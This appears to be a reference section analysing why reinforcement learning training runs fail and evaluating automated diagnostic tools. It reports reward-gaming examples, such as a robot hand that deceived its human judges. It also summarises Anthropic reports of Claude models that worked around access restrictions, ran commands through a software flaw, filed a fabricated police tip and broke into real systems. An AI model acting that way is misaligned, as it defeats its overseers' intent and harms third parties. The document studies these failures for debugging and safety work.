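Dharna and colleagues, who include Krakovna, gathered their 26 accounts differently. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave, and looked for surprises that came up during research on something else. The researchers involved described 16 of the cases first-hand for the collection. The rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions, and the compilers contacted some of the people concerned for details. The collection is therefore better documented than the older list, but not all of its cases are failures. Two of its five groups cover superhuman performance and scientific discovery, and one account describes an unconventional move by the program AlphaGo that shocked Go players in 2016.

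### Studies of developers' posts

Two research teams studied the problems developers ask for help with. Nikanjam and colleagues began with 2,072 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and kept the 329 that had an accepted answer. They added 432 closed reports from GitHub, a site where developers share code. From these 761 items, they discarded ordinary programming errors, bugs in the libraries and items with no clear cause. This left 47 reports, from which they labelled 27 faults of 11 types. Four types concern updating the neural networks, three the program's interaction with the environment, two exploration and two the network's output layer.

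They also asked 210 developers and researchers whether they had encountered these faults, and 19 replied. Missing exploration stood out, since 12 of the 19 had encountered it and rated it both serious and hard to fix. With so few replies, the true share among such developers could be from about 41% to 81%, even if those who replied were typical. Three respondents mentioned problems with defining the task, including its reward function, but the study excluded these as not directly related to faults in the program.

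Thomas and colleagues studied developers who use an existing library instead of writing the algorithm themselves. Their 2,787 items consist of 1,667 forum posts and 1,120 items from GitHub. They found 48 fault types in eight categories. Their written descriptions distinguish about 45 of these:

| Category | Types described | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | 12 | too few training episodes |
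| Reward function | 8 | reward too rare |
| Environment setup | 7 | wrong episode-end flags |
| Exploration | 7 | no exploration at all |
| Network update | 5 | updates too frequent or too rare |
| Replay buffer | 3 | buffer too small |
| Inference | 2 | random actions left on after training |
| Regularisation | 1 | badly chosen entropy setting |

Two people labelled each item independently, and the study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

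α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The average alpha was 0.546 at first, which means that the labellers disagreed 45% as much as they would have by chance. A common rule is to reject data with an alpha below 0.667. After the labellers met to resolve their differences, alpha was 0.926, but a different team might have reached a different consensus. Even people who can see the code and the accepted answer often disagree about the kind of fault.

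Nikanjam and colleagues found 11 types of fault, and only six of them reappear in the later study. One reason is that some faults arise only when developers write an algorithm from scratch, so users of a finished library can't make those mistakes.

### A recount of the specification gaming list

The table applies the repair test to the 29 reinforcement learning entries. The counts are this reference's own, based mainly on the list's short descriptions.

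| Source | Entries | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fault | 14 | bicycle, boat race, soccer robot, Lego block, line follower, long legs, pancake, Roomba, robot hand, goal classifier, four Atari games with learned rewards |
| Environment bug | 6 | moving table, HalfCheetah, hide-and-seek, treasure room, Sonic, wall sensor |
| Optimizer pathology | 1 | planner with a learned model |
| Observation fault | 0 | |
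| Goal misgeneralization | 0 | |
| Unclear | 8 | Elevator Action, Road Runner, running gaits, reappearing key, pinball, Go, football, text generator |

Most of the reward faults are simple. A robot rewarded for staying on a track avoided a curve by alternating left and right turns to reverse along the straight section. A simulated pancake maker threw its pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground for as long as possible. An agent that could redesign its own body grew extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward. The limits on its body worked as designed, so the fault lies in the reward, which the agent could earn by reaching the goal by any method.

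Some of the failures came from bugs in the environment. A robot arm that had to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent found a sequence of actions that kept it in a treasure room forever, collecting points, when the game should have moved it to the next level. In *Sonic*, an agent slipped through walls.

The single optimizer pathology concerns agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. The planner tends to favor the parts of the environment that the model predicts worst, so it produces unrealistic plans. The flaw is in the learned model, which is part of the learning algorithm, rather than in the real environment. The count excludes a similar entry, in which an agent learned to stop monsters from shooting inside a learned model of a game, because an evolution strategy trained that agent.

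Three of the unclear cases could be sorted if we knew how much reward the intended behaviour would have earned. In *Elevator Action*, the agent stays on the first floor and kills the same enemy over and over for a small reward. If playing properly would earn more, the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly and the learner got stuck, but if it would earn less, the reward is at fault. The same question applies to the *Road Runner* agent that kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2, and to a simulated runner that hops and dives. Researchers could settle each case by having a script or a person perform the intended behaviour and recording the return.

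In four others, it isn't clear whether the environment worked as its designers meant. The key that reappears in *Montezuma's Revenge* may be an intended feature. A pinball agent nudges the table so that the ball keeps crossing a high-scoring switch, without triggering the tilt penalty that should discourage nudging. A Go program passes forever, although two passes in a row normally end the game. In the football case, a player facing only a goalkeeper kicks the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper has to throw it back in, which gives the player a clear shot.

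About half of the entries are reward faults, and the share would rise to nearly three quarters if these seven cases were all reward faults too. Only one labeller sorted the entries, so the early disagreement in the study by Thomas and colleagues is a reason to treat differences of two or three entries as meaningless.

### The hard cases

An evolution strategy also produced the *Qbert* cliff loop, so the loop falls outside the 29, but it is a good test of the rule. Changing either the points for luring the enemy off the cliff or the rule for extra lives would have ended the loop. Both are rules of the game, and nothing in the account suggests that either malfunctioned. But according to the workbook by Shah and Krakovna, the aim of the game is to switch all the cubes to a target colour, and the score is only a stand-in for that. Rewarding finished cubes would correct the mismatch without altering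 the game, so the loop is a reward fault. The million-point run from the same experiments is an environment bug, because the game failed to continue.

The flipped Lego block looks easy to classify as a reward failure. The robot earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, and turning the block over raises that face, so nothing in the description suggests faulty physics. The workbook credits the example to a bug report for the Gym software, which would suggest an environment bug. That attribution is probably a mix-up with the moving table, since the list cites a Gym bug report for the table and a 2017 paper on robot manipulation for the Lego block.

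A properly stacked block earns the same reward as a flipped one, but flipping is faster, so it has a higher discounted return. If the robot can flip the block in 10 steps but needs 30 to stack it, and the discount factor is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 for the flip and 0.74 for the stack.

The Roomba that drove backwards had a reward fault, although its lack of rear sensors to detect collisions could suggest an observation fault. If the robot had been told about every rear collision but its reward had stayed the same, it would still have earned more by reversing quickly than by driving forward and triggering the front bumpers. Penalising rear collisions would remove that advantage. A rear bumper would help only if its signal entered the reward calculation. The evidence for the story is thin, since the list's only original source is a tweet by the hobbyist who built the robot.

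The same reasoning applies to the robot hand that moved between the camera and the object. The camera worked, and the robot had all the information it needed. The people judging its behaviour couldn't tell from that viewpoint whether the hand had grasped the object, so they approved movements that only looked like a grasp. Giving the judges a second camera view would probably have prevented this, but giving one to the robot would not. The reward came from their judgements, so this is a reward failure, even though the fix is a camera.

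The hide-and-seek entry combines four behaviours. The agents moved by applying forces to themselves, so a seeker could stand on a box, grab it and ride it to a hider. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. All three depend on physics that the designers hadn't intended. In the fourth, hiders ran away endlessly with a box when the reward contained no penalty for leaving the play area. The table lists the entry as an environment bug because three of the four behaviours are.

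The runaway hiders show why the line between a reward fault and an environment bug can be unclear. Dharna and colleagues, who describe their own categories as somewhat overlapping, trace failures to an underspecified reward or an "unarticulated constraint". The designers of hide-and-seek could have supplied their missing constraint through the reward, by penalising agents for leaving, or through the environment, by adding a wall. The failure is an environment bug if the designers believed that the area was already closed, but a reward fault if they knew that it was open and expected the agents to stay inside anyway. The agents behave identically in both cases, so only the designers can say which it was.

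The last hard case is a text generator that Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019. After a change to the code, a language model meant to produce pleasant text produced obscene text instead. The developers explained that the bug had flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have led to incoherent text, but that it had also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The usual training reward is the reward model's score r minus this penalty for drifting from the starting model:

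R = r − β × KL

Flipping the sign of R gives −r + β × KL, which rewards bad text and also rewards drifting into nonsense. The account makes sense if the bug flipped the penalty inside R as well. R was then r + β × KL, and reversing it gave

−r − β × KL

Flipping the penalty twice left it unchanged, so the model stayed close to natural language while training pushed it toward the text that the reward model rated worst.

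The behaviour looks like the result of a badly chosen reward, but the reward model's scores were correct. If the sign changed before the reward reached the trainer, this was an observation fault. If it changed inside the learning algorithm, it was an optimizer pathology. The account doesn't include the location of the faulty line, so the table counts the case as unclear, although an engineer with the code could find it in minutes. Logging the reward model's raw score beside the reward that the trainer maximises would have exposed the fault, because one would fall as the other rose.

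### Why the records can't give base rates

The next table sorts all three records by source. For the studies of developers, it counts fault types, not how often developers reported each type. The sorting is again this reference's own.

| Source | Exploit list (29 entries) | Nikanjam and colleagues (11 types) | Thomas and colleagues (about 45 types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fault | 14 | 0 | 4 |
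| Observation fault | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Environment bug or design | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimizer pathology | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear or none of these | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The category names used by Thomas and colleagues can mislead here. Four of their eight reward types concern how the reward is defined. The other four concern the discount factor or how the program scales or processes the reward, and most of these count as settings of the learning algorithm.

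The same set of failures could produce both the exploit list and the developer studies, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose 1,000 training runs fail, of which 900 learn nothing useful and 100 learn an exploit. Researchers submit 20 of the exploits to a list that accepts only exploits. Of the developers whose agents learned nothing useful, 5% ask a forum for help, compared with 1% of those whose agents found an exploit, who have less reason to ask because their scores are rising. The forum then has 45 posts about agents that learned nothing useful and one about an exploit. Neither the list nor the forum matches the true split of 90% to 10%.

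Goal misgeneralization is missing from all three columns for similar reasons. The list has a companion that covers it separately. A developer whose agent has learned to pursue the wrong goal well sees a high score, and so has nothing to ask about until the situation changes.

The forum studies were also unlikely to include faults that nobody could diagnose, because both Nikanjam and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues required forum posts to have an accepted answer. Nikanjam and colleagues excluded 1,743 questions for this reason. In a sample of 207 of these, about a third had a helpful reply that the person asking had not marked as accepted, but 27% concerned implementing an algorithm from scratch or applying one to a specific problem, and had no definite answer.

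Repeated reports from one research programme distort the exploit list too. Five of the list's 14 reward faults come from two papers on learning rewards from people. That share reflects how carefully those researchers recorded their failures more than how often learned rewards fail.

### Verma's six causes

A record of one person's failed runs avoids some of this selection because it can include failures that were neither amusing nor solved. Verma wrote such a record, a book about training language models on one or a few GPUs, and concluded that "the optimizer is rarely the problem". Verma attributes failures to six other causes and gives a sign of each.

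| Verma's cause | Sign | Source under the repair test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the untrained model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks | choice of tasks |
| Reward | training reward rises while the task measure falls | reward fault |
| Evaluation | the result changes with the test method | none, because the measurement is wrong |
| Framework | the reward stays flat and no error appears | optimizer pathology or observation fault |
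| Infrastructure | a healthy run dies after hours | none |
| Configuration | the run crashes almost at once | usually optimizer pathology |

Verma considers the reward the most overlooked of the six causes. Verma recommends checking all six before changing any of the algorithm's settings, since each has a quick test. Many of the checks take so little time that this makes sense even if Verma is wrong about how common the causes are.

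Verma uses "algorithm" in a narrow sense, which makes the conclusion less surprising. In one framework fault, padding (meaningless tokens that fill up short answers) counts towards the loss. In another, the updated weights are not copied to the program that writes the answers. One configuration fault is an unsuitable clipping limit. All three are optimizer pathologies as defined here, because the definition includes the implementation and settings of the learning algorithm.

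Verma's own case history also fits the conclusion poorly. It follows six training runs of the 14-billion-parameter model that never learned to repair software projects:

| Run | What went wrong | What Verma blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps | clipping rule |
| 2 | entropy held, but the reward was still sparse and noisy | no separate cause |
| 3 | reward declined | bias related to answer length |
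| 4 | first stable reward, but overfitting | too few tasks |
| 5 | collapse around step 20 | constant learning rate |
| 6 | stable to step 146, then no further progress | task too hard for the model |

The faults in runs 1, 3 and 5 are optimizer pathologies, and only those in runs 4 and 6 concern the data. Someone who had looked only at the last run would have blamed the data and missed the three optimizer faults. The attributions are also uncertain, because some repairs changed several things at once. Verma acknowledges that the second run combined several fixes and was not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it which change stopped the collapse.

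The book doesn't count runs by cause, so "rarely" is Verma's impression. Verma mostly used published algorithms that other people had already debugged, on small machines where memory and disk space run out easily. A developer who writes an algorithm from scratch will probably see more of the faults that Nikanjam and colleagues found. The book is most useful for the kinds of failure that the other records omit, such as a run that crashes because the disk is full, or one that looks successful because its test was too small.

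### A developer's report on unintended actions

Companies that train large models also publish accounts of their failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, groups incidents with its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
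- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes two incidents in the second category. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form with an invented sighting related to a murder case, and Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the authorities processed. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

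These categories describe what the models did, so they are symptoms. The false police tip, for example, could have come from at least three sources. Training may have rewarded completed forms whether or not their contents were true, which would be a reward fault. If all the forms in training were harmless copies that the model was right to fill in, it may have learned to complete any form, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or the test may have reached the real website by mistake instead of a copy, which would be an environment bug. Choosing between these explanations would require the instructions for that task, the rewards for similar tasks in training, and the intended network settings.

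Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, that Anthropic said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. This suggests a problem with training rather than a broken test, but it does not distinguish between the first two explanations. The training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour or lacked the relevant situations.

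Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This stops such actions from reaching real websites during the tests, but the model would presumably still fill in the form if it had access. Under the repair test, this change is a workaround and gives no evidence about the failure's source.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, is more specific. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Correcting the connection would have kept them out of those systems, so the break-ins count as an environment bug. If the models should also have realised that the systems were real and stopped, that is a separate failure with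 its own possible sources.

The September report also comes closer to a base rate than any of the lists, because it states how many records the company searched. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not the rate at which the models misbehave when they have the chance, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. To get a rate for each source of failure, someone would also have to trace every incident back to the training system, as the checks in the earlier sections do for a single run.

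## Tools that diagnose failed training runs automatically

Finding the source of one failed run can take an engineer days, and several research groups have built tools to do part of the work. Some read the logs of a run and match them against known patterns. Others change one part of the training, run it again and compare the results.

### Rules that watch a run

Early tools inspected the code without running it. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) describes DRLinter, which turns a reinforcement learning program into a graph and looks for faults in it. Its developers tested it on 15 programs with planted errors and 6 real ones. Tools of this kind can spot a missing line, but not a learning rate that is too high for the task.

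*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that attaches to a program during training. It records rewards, states, actions, network weights and the exploration rate, and checks them against a fixed list of rules. When a value breaks a rule, the tool prints a warning with likely causes and suggested fixes. Some rules apply only to the first fifth of the episodes, when the agent should be exploring, and others only to the last fifth, when its behaviour should have settled.

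One of RLExplorer's rules detects sudden changes in the policy. It compares the network's outputs for a fixed batch of states before and after an update, and warns if the KL divergence between them exceeds 0.1. For a policy with two equally likely actions, an update that raises the probability of one to about 71% crosses that limit. A high learning rate, a coding error or a sudden change in the incoming data could all trigger the warning.

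RLExplorer's rule for rewards computes the standard deviation of returns over a window of successive episodes and fits a straight line to the resulting values. Early in training, it warns if the values stay within about 0.1 of the line, because an exploring agent's returns should vary more erratically. Late in training, it warns if the line's slope exceeds 0.25 in either direction or if the agent is stuck at a low reward.

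None of this can show whether the reward expresses the intended objective. In case (a) of the corridor, an agent that loops at the marker earns 2.5 in every episode. The spread is zero, the line is flat and the return is higher than the designers thought possible, so the late reward checks pass. The loop could trigger another rule, which checks for states that repeat within an episode. But the usual explanation for that warning is that the agent has settled too early and needs to explore more, which would lead the engineer to examine the learner instead of the reward.

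The limits are also absolute numbers, so they suit some reward scales better than others. At the start of a healthy corridor run, returns are 0 or 1 about equally often. Their standard deviation over windows of 20 episodes stays within a few hundredths of 0.5, so RLExplorer would report stagnation even though nothing is wrong. Users can change the limits, but they first need to know what a healthy run looks like.

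Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on faulty programs from a programming forum. From 426 posts, they obtained 11 programs that they could reproduce, with 12 faults in total. RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of the 12 faults (83%) and increased running time by 16% on average. With so few faults, the true rate for programs like these could be from 52% to 98%. Nine of the programs were attempts at CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and ten used DQN or a close variant. Most of the faults were in the learner, two concerned the end of the episode, and none was a badly chosen reward. The two faults that the tool missed were an incorrect calculation of the discounted return and the absence of part of a network. All 11 programs were faulty, so the test did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms on healthy ones.

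The second test was a study with 15 practitioners. Each had 15 minutes to find five planted faults by hand and then another 10 minutes with RLExplorer. On average, they found 0.87 faults by hand and a further 3.13 with the tool. The claim that it finds 3.6 times more faults comes from these averages. Six of the 15 found nothing by hand.

That comparison probably overstates the tool's advantage. Everyone worked by hand first, so they knew the program better by the time they used the tool, and no control group worked by hand in both periods. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, and at least three of the five faults corresponded directly to one of the tool's rules. The study does suggest that an automated checklist helps people find the faults it covers. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that a warning may not lead to the right cause.

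### From telemetry to a fault label

Someone has to write each rule in a fixed list. Alternatively, a program can learn the patterns from the logs of many runs with deliberately planted faults. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* did this for language models in May 2026. The paper's diagnostic tool is called RFT-FM, and its collection of runs, RFT-FaultBench, contains 768 runs with planted faults and 11 normal ones, all on one arithmetic-style reasoning task.

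| Family | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Reward | inflated rewards, rewards near zero, reward hacking |
| Generation | empty answers, repetition, answers too short, answers too long |
| Optimization | exploding KL divergence, frozen updates, entropy collapse |
| Credit assignment | value estimates that don't match returns, unstable advantages, delayed credit |
| Tools and environment | failed tool calls, corrupted observations, wrong episode ends |

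"Advantage" in the fourth row means an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. Each of the 16 fault types has 20 easy runs and 28 hard ones, in which the faults leave weaker or more local traces. The program that planted the faults could vary their strength, delay them, switch them on and off, or let them grow gradually.

RFT-FM works from telemetry, the numbers that the training program records at every step, such as reward, KL divergence, entropy, answer length and loss. It turns them into a label in three stages:

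- It builds a profile of healthy training from normal runs.
- It measures how far a new run departs from that profile in five respects (reward, KL divergence, entropy, stability of returns and quality of generation), combines the departures into a severity score and flags the run if the score passes a threshold.
- It summarises how the departures develop over 20 training steps and assigns the fault label that best fits this summary.

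Suppose reward in healthy runs rises by an average of 0.30 over 20 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A run whose reward rises by only 0.05 is five standard deviations below that average. If its answers have also shrunk to almost nothing, this suggests that the agent is returning empty answers. If their length is normal, rewards near zero become a more likely diagnosis.

The main results are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of faults that the tool catches:

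F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

RFT-FM scored 88% at detecting easy faults and 74% at detecting hard ones. When identifying which of the 16 fault types was present, it averaged 86% across types on easy faults and 42% on hard ones. Random guessing would score about 6%, so even the hard runs contain some information about the fault.

RFT-FM also attempts repairs. A language model receives the diagnosis and changes the training settings, then the run restarts or resumes. The next table shows the hard-setting scores by family, then the repair results.

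| Family | Detection F1, hard | Diagnosis F1, hard | Repairs that lowered severity | Median change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 75% | 53% | 40% | 63% worse |
| Generation | 73% | 43% | 60% | 18% better |
| Optimization | 76% | 49% | 27% | 27% worse |
| Credit assignment | 71% | 39% | 27% | 38% worse |
| Tools and environment | 59% | 68% | 73% | 13% better |

The family diagnosis scores average 50%, but they come from a separate calculation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 42% for exact types. Across all families, 46% of repairs lowered the severity score, and the median change was a 6% worsening.

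### What the detection and repair scores show

RFT-FM's detection score is less impressive than it looks because almost every run in the collection is faulty. A program that flagged every run as faulty without examining it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 98% and an F1 of 99% on the 448 hard faulty runs and 11 normal ones. On the easy runs, its F1 would be 98%. Both F1 scores are higher than RFT-FM's.

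RFT-FM caught 79% of the easy faults and 59% of the hard ones, with a precision of 99.6% in both cases. These figures are consistent with one false alarm among the 11 normal runs, so the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 41%. If the rate were one in eleven, a team with 10 faulty runs out of 100 would get about eight false alarms, along with about eight correct ones if the faults were easy to detect or six if they were hard.

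A diagnostic tool has to both detect a fault and identify its type. RFT-FM identified the right type for 39% of the hard faults. If its success at detection and identification were independent, it would do both for about 23% of them. The real share is probably higher, since faults that are easy to detect should also be easier to identify, but it can't exceed 39%.

The repair result looks no better than chance. The percentages in the table are consistent with 80 attempts, five for each type of fault. If the changes in settings had no effect, random variation would give about half of the second runs a lower severity score than the first. The observed share was 46%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. To show that the repairs helped, the researchers would have to rerun the same faulty jobs unchanged for comparison. The severity score measures how unusual the telemetry looks, so a repair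 could lower it without helping the model solve more problems.

### Why a label may not name a source

The repair test is whether a diagnosis identifies the part of the training system to correct. Several of the 16 labels fail this test because they name symptoms. Entropy collapse, for example, is a fall in entropy, which is one of the numbers the tool reads. The first of Verma's runs on software bugs would fit this label, but Verma blamed the clipping rule, which an engineer with only the label would still have to discover. The labels for empty answers and exploding KL divergence can also be correct without identifying the source of the failure.

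The way the researchers selected runs also makes the task easier. After each run, a program checked whether the planted fault had produced the expected signature in the telemetry, and only runs that passed entered the collection. This makes sense for a first study of whether signatures differ, but it excludes faults that don't show up in the logs, and these may be common. Most of Gou and Lu's faulty runs, for example, passed both of their checks on the learning curve. A similar filter would have discarded most of those runs, and a detector tested on the rest would have looked far better than it was. RFT-FM's recall of 59% therefore applies only to hard faults that left a recognisable trace, and its recall over all hard faults would be lower by an unknown amount.

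The families group together faults that need different repairs. For example, someone told that the fault lies in "tools and environment" may have to check the task code, the tools and everything between them and the model. This family had the best diagnosis score on hard faults, but a correct family label narrows the search less here than in any other family.

Goal misgeneralization does not appear, and it would be hard to include in any version of this method, because a model that learns the wrong goal from correct rewards can produce exactly the same telemetry as a healthy run. An environment bug like the one in case (d), which leaves the training return at its maximum, can do the same.

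All training and test runs share one task and are short, mostly 20 to 40 steps. The evaluation split the runs into five parts and tested on each in turn, so it measures how well the tool handles new runs of a familiar task. In the same study, removing the profile of healthy training cut recall from 79% to 12% on easy faults and from 59% to 1% on hard ones, which suggests that this familiarity matters a lot. An engineer whose new task has never trained successfully has no healthy runs to build the profile from. The tool would be most useful to a team that trains the same kind of model on the same kind of task many times and wants to know when something has changed.

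Simpler methods come close to RFT-FM at detecting hard faults and diagnosing easy ones. On hard faults, RFT-FM's detection score averaged 70.8% over the five families, against 69.5% and 68.9% for two general-purpose detectors. On easy faults, its diagnosis score averaged 91.5%, against 89.7% for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known runs. RFT-FM had a clear advantage only in diagnosing hard faults, where it averaged 50.2%, against 36.8% for the best alternative.

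### Predicting the effect of one change

An experiment can add evidence that the logs do not contain. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs a whole training setup from a task description, an environment and a program that measures success. A language model writes the observation processing and the reward, and chooses the learner and its settings. When training fails, it proposes an explanation, states which change should help and which behaviour should improve, and runs a comparison with the other parts held fixed. The system stores the result with the test conditions, so an idea that failed with one learner can still be tried with another.

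The clearest comparison comes from DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach the exit. Jin and colleagues kept the observations, the reward and the exploration method fixed and changed only the learner and four of its settings. PPO solved the task with one of five seeds, while A2C, a related algorithm, solved it with all five. Chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, but A2C also succeeded with five new seeds in longer training. The reward and the observations were evidently good enough, and the problem was in the learner. It is unclear whether the algorithm or one of its settings was responsible, because they changed together.

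No learning curve could have settled this, because the success rate is equally low whichever part is at fault.

The second comparison shows how such an experiment can mislead. The task requires a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and move it to a target. By the eleventh round of the search, the policies could reach and lift the ball but often failed to carry it. After comparing 14 of the better episodes with two of the worse ones, the system proposed a simpler observation without seven derived features, mostly distances between hand, ball and target. It predicted that the ball would reach the target area more often. The test used the same reward, learner, settings and seeds for both versions:

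| Observation | Ball carried near the target | Success with seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the seven features | 60% | 1% | 97% | 75% |
| without them | 38% | 1% | 92% | 12% |

The system's prediction failed, and the system recorded it as falsified. Testing the prediction and keeping the unfavourable result was good practice. But the table doesn't show that the simpler observation is worse, because almost all of the difference in success comes from one seed, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 50 percentage points.

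The system's rule for judging predictions is too lenient for data this noisy. It accepts a prediction if the average and most of the paired seeds improve, and rejects it if the average and most of the paired seeds get worse. With three seeds and no real effect, normally distributed noise would produce one of these verdicts about 84% of the time, so the system would usually store a false lesson. Jin and colleagues state that the verdicts are working labels, not calibrated probabilities.

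In the next round, new settings for the same learner raised success to 97% with the seven features and 91% without them, and the variation between seeds almost disappeared. So both observations contained what the agent needed, and the settings had been the main obstacle. In the round after that, different settings brought the design with the seven features back to 0% on all three seeds, although those runs also began some training episodes with help from an older policy.

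FARL performs strongly as a design tool. On the hand task, it reached 97% success with 5 million training steps per policy, while two other automated systems reached 0% and a standard PPO setup reached 1%. The contribution of its diagnosis is less clear. When Jin and colleagues repeated the search without detailed evidence about behaviour or the record of earlier experiments, success on DoorKey fell from 100% to 0%, and a four-legged robot rewarded for distance went from 273 metres to roughly zero. But the reduced searches also used much less training (8 million steps against 1.8 billion for the robot), so a fair test would give both versions the same training budget.

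### Tracing a fault against a reference

Amazon's Plumbline system, whose one-step gradient comparison can test a learner's code, uses far fewer resources to diagnose failures by experiment. When a check or a run fails, a language model reads the records and forms a hypothesis. It chooses the least resource-intensive test that could reject that hypothesis, and narrows the search from the whole run to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. It then reruns the failed job with one change to confirm the cause or the fix. A human reviewer approves the plan and confirms each problem.

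Wen and colleagues describe a job on eight machines that ran out of memory in its first update. The logs showed a single request for hundreds of gigabytes but didn't name the operation that made it. A request that large suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. The system reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then read the code and found an operation whose memory use grew with the square of the text's length. The resulting formula exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the logs. Finding the cause took one test of about half an hour on one machine.

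That job crashed, but the same method also works on faults that don't cause a crash. One program swapped the rows and columns of some matrices when it loaded the weights of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their shape. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's checks for stable training. Reading the loading code revealed the error, and comparing one training step with the model's official code confirmed it.

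Comparisons with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the study's 32 silent problems. Watching whole runs found one, and reading code found two. At least half of the silent problems were in runs that had passed every check on their overall course, which is strong evidence against relying on curves, at least for errors in training code. Of all 61 diagnoses, including those of problems that weren't silent, 50 identified the code responsible.

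Wen and colleagues count only the problems they found, so the number they missed is unknown. They also don't report how many hypotheses turned out to be wrong. The checks cover only supervised training and need a reference. For one of the five models, no suitable reference existed yet, so part of its code was not judged.

*ProbeAgent* applies a similar idea to finished agents. It proposes a cause for a failure, such as stopping before saving a required file, and builds at least three new tasks that contain the same trigger in a different setting. If the error returns in at least two thirds of them, the system classifies it as the agent's behaviour. If it never returns, the system attributes the failure to something specific to the original task. This can keep an engineer from retraining an agent because of one odd task. But every new task contains the suspected trigger, so a recurring error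 doesn't show that the trigger causes it, and the agent might make the same mistake without it. The test also doesn't show whether a recurring error came from the reward, the training situations or the learner.

### What controlled changes can separate, and at what price

Controlled changes to a training run can distinguish sources of failure that look the same in the logs. For example, the full-state test distinguishes cases (b) and (c) of the corridor by changing only the observations. A language model that can propose and run such changes can get better evidence than any classifier of training curves.

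The amount of training an experiment needs depends on what it measures. Plumbline mostly predicts the result of one computation, such as a gradient or a memory request. That result is exact or nearly so, so one short run is enough. FARL predicts how well an agent will learn, which varies from seed to seed. Its comparison of two observations on the hand task trained six policies for 5 million steps each, or 30 million in total, and was inconclusive. By the earlier rule of thumb for seeds, a difference of 22 points with a standard deviation of 50 needs about 80 seeds for each version. That would take 800 million steps, about twice as many as the whole search for that task used. Large effects need far fewer steps, and the DoorKey comparison took only 3 million.

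It therefore makes sense to start with exact comparisons wherever the right answer is known, and to save experiments on learning for questions where the expected effect is large. Logs can still help to choose which experiment to run.

Faults that hide one another further increase the number of runs needed. Suppose an engineer suspects five parts. Correcting one part at a time takes six versions, including the original, or 30 runs with five seeds each. But if two faults each ruin training alone, none of these versions will work. Testing every combination would take 32 versions and 160 runs. If every part has a trusted replacement, the engineer can instead correct all five, check that training succeeds, and then put the suspect parts back one at a time, which also takes only six versions. In the corridor with both a stale flag and weak exploration, restoring either fault lowers the return from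 1.0 to 0.5, so the engineer can detect each one separately. This method can still miss a fault that does harm only in combination with another, and new projects often lack trusted replacements.

A change that works may also be a workaround that leaves the underlying fault in place. FARL keeps any change that improves success, so in case (a) a similar system might keep a lower discount factor.

Finally, a diagnostic system can only test the parts it is allowed to change. FARL treats the environment and the measure of success as fixed and evaluates every policy from the task's usual starting states. In cases (d) and (e), the policy would score 100% on that evaluation, so FARL would have no failure to explain. Tests that distinguish between candidate goals could expose the problem, but a person still has to think of the goals.

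The table below shows whether each tool has been tested on each of the five sources. "Tested" means researchers gave the tool faults of a known kind and counted how many it identified. "Partly tested" means the faults covered only part of the source, the labels or the selection of runs make the result less clear, or nobody knew the true source in advance. For comparison, the table includes Gou and Lu's step ledger and the language-model judges that look for reward exploits. It leaves out *ProbeAgent*, which doesn't assign failures to parts of the training system.

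| Tool | Reward fault | Observation fault | Environment bug | Optimizer pathology | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLExplorer | untested | partly tested | untested | tested | untested |
| RFT-FM | partly tested | partly tested | partly tested | partly tested | untested |
| FARL | untested | partly tested | untested | partly tested | untested |
| Plumbline | untested | partly tested | untested | partly tested | untested |
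| Step ledger | untested | tested, in transit only | untested | untested | untested |
| Judges of reward exploits | tested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
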